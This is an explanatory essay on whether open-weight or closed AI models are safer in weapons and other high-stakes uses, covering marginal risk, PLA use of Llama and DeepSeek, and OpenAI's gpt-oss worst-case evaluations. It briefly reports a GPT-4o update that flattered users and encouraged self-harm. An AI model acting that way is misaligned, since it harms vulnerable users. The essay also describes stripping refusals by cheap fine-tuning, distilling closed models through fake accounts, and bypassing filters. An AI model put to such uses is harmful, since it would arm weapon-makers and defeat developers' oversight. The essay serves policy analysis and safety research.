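# Open-Weight and Closed AI Systems in Weapons and Other High-Stakes Uses: Which Are Safer and More Trustworthy?

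## What open and closed AI systems are, and what safety means in weapons

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data to recognise images, write text and code, or choose actions. Some developers, such as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their strongest models private and sell access to them. Others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish models that anyone can download and run. Both kinds have military uses, and governments and researchers disagree about which is safer. The disagreement is partly technical and partly about whose safety counts. An officer who relies on a model wants it to work as expected and stay under their control, while other people want to know what a stranger could do with the same model.

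### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

The main thing a developer publishes or withholds is the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to an input. Training is expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed. Running a finished model is much cheaper. A computer loads the weights, takes in a question or a photograph, and calculates an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do this without the developer knowing.

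They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might do this to get better medical notes. The same procedure can change what the model refuses to do.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is usually wrong because an open-source model also comes with its code, information about its training data and a licence that permits free use and change. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have downloadable weights but a restrictive licence and no training code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its code and data, so the word "open" tends to overstate how much they know about it.

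Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Others exist only on the provider's server, such as filters that scan requests and answers, identity checks on customers, and staff who watch accounts for signs of misuse. Downloading the weights brings only the safeguards built into them. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch them off.

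Trained refusals are also fragile. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with only ten hostile examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They did this to both the open-weight Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. The paper concludes that the real weakness is fine-tuning, which restricting downloads doesn't address. That seems partly right, but a closed provider that offers fine-tuning can screen the examples customers send and mix in safety examples of its own. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency, describes this defence as unreliable once the weights are publicly available.

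Fine-tuning can also do this damage by accident. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets has weakened models' refusals. An organisation that adapts a model to its own work therefore can't assume that the original safety tests still apply.

Filtering the training data looks more durable than adding defences after training. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times more effective at preventing hostile fine-tuning, though it may also weaken some useful abilities. It appears to work best where a developer can leave out most of a scientific field. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

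### Four arrangements

A developer can keep its model closed but install it inside the customer's own network. This arrangement matters a lot to armed forces, but the simple contrast between open and closed obscures it.

| Arrangement | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who can monitor its use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, hosted by the developer | The developer; others see only answers unless the developer grants more | The developer, at any time; customers only through a fine-tuning service, if one exists | The developer | The developer, for one customer or for all |
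| Closed, installed on a customer's network | The developer; the customer can test answers, and sees more only if the contract allows it | The developer, through new versions that the customer installs; the customer as far as the contract allows | The customer; the developer sees what the customer passes on | The customer, at once; the developer can end support or decline to renew |
| Open-weight | Anyone can examine the weights, though the training data and code may be secret | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy only | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy only |
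| Fully open-source | Anyone can examine the weights, the code and the information about training data | Anyone, with a better chance of understanding or repeating the training | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy only | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy only |

The entries for the installed closed model depend heavily on the contract and the network. Standard definitions tend to miss this arrangement. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, none of which covers it, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines closed models as ones that users cannot move to other computing infrastructure. On an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet, the developer cannot monitor accounts or switch anything off remotely. It keeps control only through the model's trained refusals and the usage policy, which sets out what the customer may do with the model.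 For the customer, this is closer to running an open-weight model than to using a chatbot on a website, with the big difference that outsiders don't have a copy.

### Three different uses

AI inside a weapon may steer a vehicle or recognise a target. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Safety here means that the weapon hits what it should and nothing else, that it keeps working when the enemy interferes, and that its operators can call it off. Trained refusals and account monitoring have almost no bearing on any of this. The software may also be far smaller than a chatbot. NTIA's report excludes models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so it probably leaves out much of what might run on a small drone.

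A decision-support system analyses information or proposes actions to a commander, who decides. One risk is that a tired person under time pressure will accept bad advice. Another is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that only a particular trigger activates.

AI can also help someone make a weapon or mount a cyberattack, for example by explaining a laboratory procedure or finding a flaw in a program. Safety here means denying that help to people who would misuse it. The loss of refusals and filters does the most damage in this kind of use.

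People often treat evidence about one of these uses as evidence about another. Someone can strip a chatbot's refusals for a few cents, which is a good reason to worry about amateur weapon-makers but no evidence about whether a drone can tell a tank from a bus. The same refusals that keep instructions from a terrorist might, on a military network, leave an officer without a lawful analysis when it is needed. The *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter of NTIA's 2024 report lists target recognition, drone swarms, combat simulation and strategic decision-making together as possible foreign military uses of open models, though these would need quite different tests.

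### Who can check it, use it, and change or stop it

The strongest argument for open weights is that they make models easier to check. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's answers to the inputs they try. White-box access also lets them examine the weights and internal activity, and a tester with their own copy can run the same version as often as they like. They also don't have to tell the developer what they are testing for, which matters to a defence ministry whose scenarios are secret. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

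Being able to inspect an open model doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults. Nobody can yet read a model's weights like ordinary program code, and open models usually come without the training data that might explain an odd answer. The developer of a closed model has that data, along with records of how people use the model, and can give auditors full access before release. The weakness is that the developer chooses the auditors. Outside testing of open models is also incomplete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests of what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning as uncommon in practice, although an attacker would use the model in that condition.

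Closed systems are safer where the concern is misuse, because their developers can control who uses them. A company that hosts its model can refuse customers or cut them off. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations, and that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public. OpenAI has a commercial interest in making this argument, but a developer really can't cut off someone who runs the model on their own hardware. Licences are a poor substitute because developers can rarely enforce them. NTIA also concluded from the same episode that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

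The case for openness is that restricting access to models also keeps out many harmless people and lets a few companies decide who can use them. Universities, poorer countries and small firms can build on a published model they could not afford to train, and they can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Defenders gain as well as attackers. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes both him and a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

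Closed weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would get a stronger model than any available to download, without any of the safeguards that run on the provider's servers.

The two sides want opposite things when it comes to stopping a system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released the same year, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. Websites can take an open-weight model down, which hinders casual misusers, but existing copies keep working, and repairs reach only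 users who choose to install them.

An armed force may see the supplier's power to change or withdraw a closed model as a problem. If the supplier can change the model overnight, the version in service may no longer be the one that passed the tests. If the supplier can withdraw it, a company has a say in whether the force can operate. The supplier can't change a copy held on the force's own computers. But militaries won't necessarily prefer open weights. CSET suggests that the United States, its partners and its adversaries may all find open models too unreliable for sensitive work, and may instead work with closed developers to get more say over the original training. A force that wants control could therefore favour either arrangement, depending on whether it fears the supplier or the other people with copies.

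### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds to what people could already do with closed models, the internet and other tools. A model could help with something terrible without its release making the world more dangerous, if people could already get the same help elsewhere.

The answer depends on what one compares the release with. Suppose 100 people attempt a harmful task, and 30 of them would succeed with help from a new open-weight model.

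| What people could use instead | Successes without the new model | Successes the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and manuals | 10 | 20 |
| The best open-weight model already published | 22 | 8 |
| A closed model whose safeguards some people get around | 27 | 3 |

All three answers are correct, so a campaigner can choose whichever supports their case. Under NTIA's strict definition, a risk is marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technologies and smaller models, and from weights already in circulation. In the example, that leaves an addition of 3.

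The baseline can also change. If the closed developer improves its filters so that only 12 people succeed with its model, the best alternative becomes the older open-weight model, and the new release now adds 8 successes even though it hasn't changed. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases accumulate. If each of ten later releases adds 3 successes to the best alternative at the time, each may look acceptable on its own, but together they raise the total from 30 to 60. NTIA itself warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe.

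NTIA's report is the main official attempt to apply this test. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and NTIA published it on 30 July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. The report weighed three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to limit access if the risks grew. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and the argument over restrictions has continued.

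In 2024 NTIA judged that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That judgement is out of date. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. A limitation that NTIA acknowledged in its method remains. Most research examines models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. NTIA also said that the marginal risk from foreign armed forces' use of open models was unknown.

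### How far open models lag behind

The agency asked the government to track how long open models take to gain an ability after it appears in the best closed models. Commenters in 2024 mostly guessed six months to a year and a half. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, put the average lag at four months.

Epoch combines many tests of ability into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how far the best open-weight model lagged by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. A stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher, gave a lag of six months. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was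 three months.

Four months probably understates the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Companies also don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that the outside companies hosting open models for testing may degrade their performance.

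Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's work up to 29 October 2026, has no newer figure for the overall lag. It does include later results for particular skills, with a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, published on 16 October, and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cyber lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, compared with six to ten months in its tests of earlier models.

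These numbers matter for the baseline for marginal risk because a new open-weight model can mostly do what some closed model could already do a few months before. Its release mainly makes existing abilities available without a provider watching how they are used. An army that OpenAI or Anthropic would refuse as a customer can download a model close in ability to those the companies were selling half a year earlier.

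## Chinese military use of Llama and DeepSeek

In November 2024, journalists and analysts reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Meta had not granted an exception. The case became a test of the claim that publishing a model's weights arms a country's rivals.

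### How the researchers built ChatBIT

Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, traced the system to a June 2024 paper by six researchers, some of them at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted the model to gather and process intelligence and give commanders reliable information, which would make it a decision-support system.

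It is unclear which version of Llama the Chinese researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, also mixes details of the two versions. Both versions were well behind the best models by late 2024.

The work probably didn't need much computing power. Cheung describes low-rank adaptation as a crucial technique for Chinese researchers who customise Llama. For a block of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, the technique leaves the 25 million original numbers unchanged and adds the product of two thin blocks, one of 5,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 5,000. Only the 80,000 numbers in the thin blocks are trained. The model keeps its general abilities and learns new vocabulary and ways of answering.

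Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that most such models are trained on. The comparison is slightly unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch, which Meta had already done. But she had reason to doubt that such a small dataset added much to the model's abilities.

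The performance claim was also weaker than it sounded. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* reported in its headline that ChatBIT allegedly performed at around 90% of the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. That figure belonged to Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, which ChatBIT outperformed on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue will naturally sound more like a military reference answer, and neither measure can show whether an intelligence assessment is correct. The researchers also gave examples, including a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna did not.

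Pomfret and Pang, reporting for Reuters, could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. The researchers didn't say whether it had entered service, and they described command decision-making as something to explore in future.

Other groups used Llama 2 for work closer to weapons. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, combined it with a second program to plan how to jam enemy radar. Llama chose the overall settings, and the other program adjusted them from moment to moment. Cheung reports that this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25–31% in a simulation. Researchers linked to Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. These papers show that Chinese defence researchers seriously experimented with Llama, but not that any military unit relied on it.

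### Llama's licence and Meta's exception

Meta's terms barred using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for developing weapons. Molly Montgomery, a policy director at Meta, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised.

Meta could do little to enforce the prohibition. It would have to learn that someone had broken the licence, identify them, and find a court with power over them. A PLA laboratory can download the weights without explaining why, run them on a military network and ignore an American judgment. Meta also could not cut off access by closing an account, because users run the weights on their own computers. The public knows about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper.

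Within days of the ChatBIT report, Meta opened Llama to American defence users. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the change allowed US government agencies and defence contractors to use the models for cybersecurity and intelligence. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that Chinese open models would become the world standard if the United States fell behind. Fortune (2024) called the timing slightly awkward because Meta was allowing American contractors to do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission.

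The exception mattered to American contractors, who can be sued and depend on government business, but it didn't change what the PLA could download. The old clause had presumably kept Llama out of some American defence projects without keeping it out of Chinese ones, which is nearly the opposite of what the US government would have wanted.

### From Llama to DeepSeek

By 2025 the PLA's interest had moved to Chinese models. In an October 2025 review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published the same month, counted dozens of procurement documents over six months calling for DeepSeek-based tools, and noted that defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools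 for the PLA.

Later work gives more detail about what the buyers wanted. The notices below come from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, and from a November 2026 report by two US House committees, which the Indian news agency IANS summarised in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

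| Date of notice | What the buyer wanted | Models named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model to run and adapt on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A training ground for cyber operations, including "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
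| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Development of software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |

A procurement notice shows that a unit wanted something, but not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked or that anyone used it. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted, yet they write that it "is deploying" these models, which requests alone can't establish. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. They also cite a notice of 10 July for a cyber training ground with almost the same wording as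 the one from March 2025, so counting both may count one project twice.

Announcements are even weaker evidence. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that it said was powered by DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Communist Party officials promoted it as an early showcase of Chinese military AI. Those claims don't establish what DeepSeek does in the vehicle. It might interpret an operator's orders while other software drives. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms respond to small, slow aircraft, but a patent filing doesn't show that the system was built. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its review existed.

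Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is odd, because planners working at that rate would spend only about 17 seconds on each scenario. Either the assessments were very simple or the human figure is not a serious estimate. The claim is also only about speed, and a commander would need to know how often the system's assessments were right.

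The public evidence therefore points to research, simulations, purchasing and some contracts, but it doesn't show DeepSeek directing a weapon in combat. Because the PLA keeps its deployed systems secret, the lack of public evidence is not strong evidence that DeepSeek isn't used this way.

### What the army gained

The release of Llama armed a rival only if it gave the PLA something that the PLA could not easily have got elsewhere. Llama clearly saved the PLA the cost of training a base model. But the ChatBIT researchers compared their system with Vicuna, which also came from Llama, so their results don't show that Llama was better than a Chinese alternative. Chinese researchers complained that Llama had too little Chinese-language data and military knowledge. By October 2024, before the ChatBIT story broke, a PLA buyer was asking for Zhipu's GLM, a Chinese model.

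William Hannas, lead analyst at CSET, thought that nobody could keep China "out of the cookie jar", given how much its best scientists worked with American ones. His argument is about research in general and doesn't show that each release was harmless. Llama may have helped more indirectly, by giving engineers across the Chinese defence industry a capable model to practise on. The methods they learned would work just as well on DeepSeek a year later.

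Some of Meta's weights probably also stayed in use. In the notice of May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for "DeepSeek-70B", which is most likely a version of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from its own R1.

Still, the argument that the PLA gains a lot from American open-weight models became much weaker once Chinese open-weight models caught up. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper published by a US congressional commission on China, reports that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap with the best Western models and that most of these laboratories publish their models' weights. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the most of any model family on Hugging Face. An American company that publishes the weights of a model no better than Qwen or DeepSeek now adds little to what the PLA can do. But releasing a model well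 ahead of the best Chinese ones would give the PLA abilities that no domestic supplier could offer.

The PLA seems to benefit from the openness of Chinese models. Its units can run them without an internet connection, adapt them to secret work and keep a tested version unchanged. Supporters of open weights promise the same advantages to other users. Foreign researchers benefit too, because they can examine the published weights, and some have tested DeepSeek's models for security faults, but they can't examine the versions that the PLA has fine-tuned.

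But the PLA might have had these advantages even if DeepSeek had kept its weights private. McFaul and Bresnick point out that commercial companies, rather than the Chinese government, build the country's most capable models. A closed Chinese developer could install a model on a military network under contract. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The department gave no evidence in that statement, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions about military use. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and they did not say what the visitors discussed.

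So American restrictions on publishing weights would not stop the PLA from using DeepSeek or Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick favour limiting China's access to advanced American chips instead, arguing that slowing the commercial laboratories would also slow the PLA, which depends on them.

### Getting at closed models

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop people in China from using it either. American companies block customers there, but intermediaries sell them access. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a 2026 committee report that found vendors openly reselling accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The top listings for Anthropic's Claude showed 50,000 transactions.

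Users can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defines as prompting a model to produce outputs that serve as training data for a different model. The technique is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that Chinese companies have used it on their models without permission. According to Just Security, Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had used more than 24,000 fake accounts.

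Military researchers have done this too. In July 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which the Jamestown Foundation had collected. In one paper, members of a PLA unit who considered outside models unsuitable for classified information had GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Cheung, in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reports that they found no significant difference in quality between GPT-3.5's summaries and the Chinese model's.

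That is a narrow task, and GPT-3.5 was an old model by the time the paper appeared in 2025. Distilled models inherit only some of the original's abilities. The total of 80 also includes work that may not involve American models, such as a PLA university's project to shrink an image-processing model for drones. Cheung judges distillation to be important but "not decisive" in Chinese AI. He also warns that military papers can appear one or two years after the work is done, so newer efforts may not have been published yet.

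Stealing the weights would give the PLA the complete model rather than selected abilities, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft.

The reply that closed models leak is therefore correct, but it doesn't make closed and open-weight models equivalent. The PLA unit had to build a substitute because it could not safely use GPT-3.5 for secret work, whereas the makers of ChatBIT could download Llama to their own computers. Anthropic could detect and close the suspicious accounts, while Meta could only object. However, developers of closed models can't recover the answers their models have already given. US officials allege that Chinese companies trained their models partly on such answers, which Moonshot denies for its Kimi K3 model. If the officials are right, some abilities of closed American models have already reached the PLA through open-weight Chinese ones.

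## The gpt-oss release and help with biological and chemical weapons

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The fear about biological and chemical weapons mostly concerns people who, unlike armies, have no engineers or suppliers of their own and might get the expert help they lack from a model. OpenAI tried to measure this danger before the release and then published its methods and results, so outsiders can check its reasoning in some detail.

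The larger model has about 117 billion weights but fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a university or a military buyer can run it in-house. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, or to be better at causing harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or withdraw access.

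### Testing the version an attacker would use

Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead modified gpt-oss themselves, as an attacker might, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

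OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The company then trained one version further in biology, with web access, and another in hacking.

OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The framework puts biological and chemical weapons in one category, but all the tests OpenAI reported in that category were about biology, so it has much less evidence for its conclusion about chemical weapons.

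METR (which evaluates AI models), SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang commented on the method as outside reviewers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. One recommendation it declined was to repeat every test with better software for helping the model plan and use tools.

### The results

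OpenAI compared the biology version with o3, a closed model it had judged below High, and with three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone could get by bypassing the public version's refusals.

| Test | Experts' score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
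|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | About the same as all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
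| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | Lower | Lower | Higher than all three |

The modified model was good at answering questions but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, which is where a novice following written instructions would probably get stuck. The model also couldn't process images, so a user couldn't show it a photograph of a failed experiment.

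Wallace and colleagues write that the modified model underperformed o3, but this slightly oversimplifies the results. In further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average, and gpt-oss was three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1. In the model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss, o3 ranks first on practical know-how as well. Overall, the modified model is still close to o3 in biology and not clearly above it.

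The hacking version gained very little from its extra training. On professional-level puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program, its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error, and it scored three points below o3. No model completed an unaided attack on any of the five simulated computer networks OpenAI set up. Most of the failures came from the model managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

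Those hacking results are now largely outdated. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

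### Was the release justified?

OpenAI said it went ahead with the release because even the modified versions did not reach the High capability level, and because other open-weight models could already do nearly as much in biology.

The first reason is stronger, as long as the researchers got close to the most that gpt-oss could do. They had better training tools than almost any attacker would have, but they admit that their specialist datasets were small and that the software around the model was simple. They also did not put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests measured harmless skills that resemble the dangerous ones, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how much the model could help with real weapons.

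Preparing the specialist data took more expertise than a novice has, but only one skilled person needs to do it, because they can post the modified weights for everyone else. People have already posted versions of other open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests. A useful test therefore has to consider both the expert who alters the model and the novice who downloads the result.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should state such assumptions before testing, including the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time. OpenAI did this better than most developers. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a result below High is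 weaker evidence of safety than a result above it would be of danger.

OpenAI's second reason was a claim about marginal risk. The researchers compared gpt-oss with Chinese models that they didn't retrain or give the same tools. If they had, those models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added less by comparison. However, gpt-oss was clearly ahead on the unpublished laboratory procedures, which models could not have memorised from the internet. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability.

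The set of models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss also changed during the evaluation. At first the main open-weight rival was DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, though gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

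Comparing each release only with existing models also lets small increases in risk accumulate, and measurement error makes those increases harder to notice. Some of OpenAI's results were uncertain by several percentage points, so a developer could report no clear difference from the last model even if its new model was slightly more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this accumulation and say that developers should look at the absolute level of risk as well as the risk each release adds.

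OpenAI's High threshold was an absolute limit, and gpt-oss appears to have been below it. The decision to release the model looks reasonable on the evidence available in August 2025. That conclusion doesn't extend to later models just because they are similar, and it depends on developers having a limit and keeping to it. The Next Web reported that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

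### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer could avoid part of this problem by releasing a model that never learned the dangerous material. OpenAI tried this to a limited extent with gpt-oss, filtering hazardous content out of its training data and cutting some biology-related data by about half. The researchers found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way.

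O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried a much more thorough filter. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One received the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, 8–9% of the total. A milder version used a second program to check the flagged documents from the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Even with this check, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

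The team then tested the models on biology questions that are related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves. Such tests can mislead, because always choosing the longest answer to the original questions gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that didn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology, including general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.

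O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. They retrained the models for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still lacked much of the knowledge that the unfiltered model had. Methods that suppress knowledge after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Some of these methods failed even when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

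This is a large improvement, but the 10,000 steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, and note that the research dataset they used and its related tests cost over $200,000 to create. They don't know how much effort an attacker would need.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When the researchers wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in each prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented the models from doing this. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the summaries.

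How much this weakness matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model gives limited extra help when it has to look something up, because the user could have found it too. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a difficult paper that a novice could find and not understand. The same weakness could be useful in a hosted system, where the developer could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to researchers it trusts. Nobody could enforce that restriction on a downloaded model.

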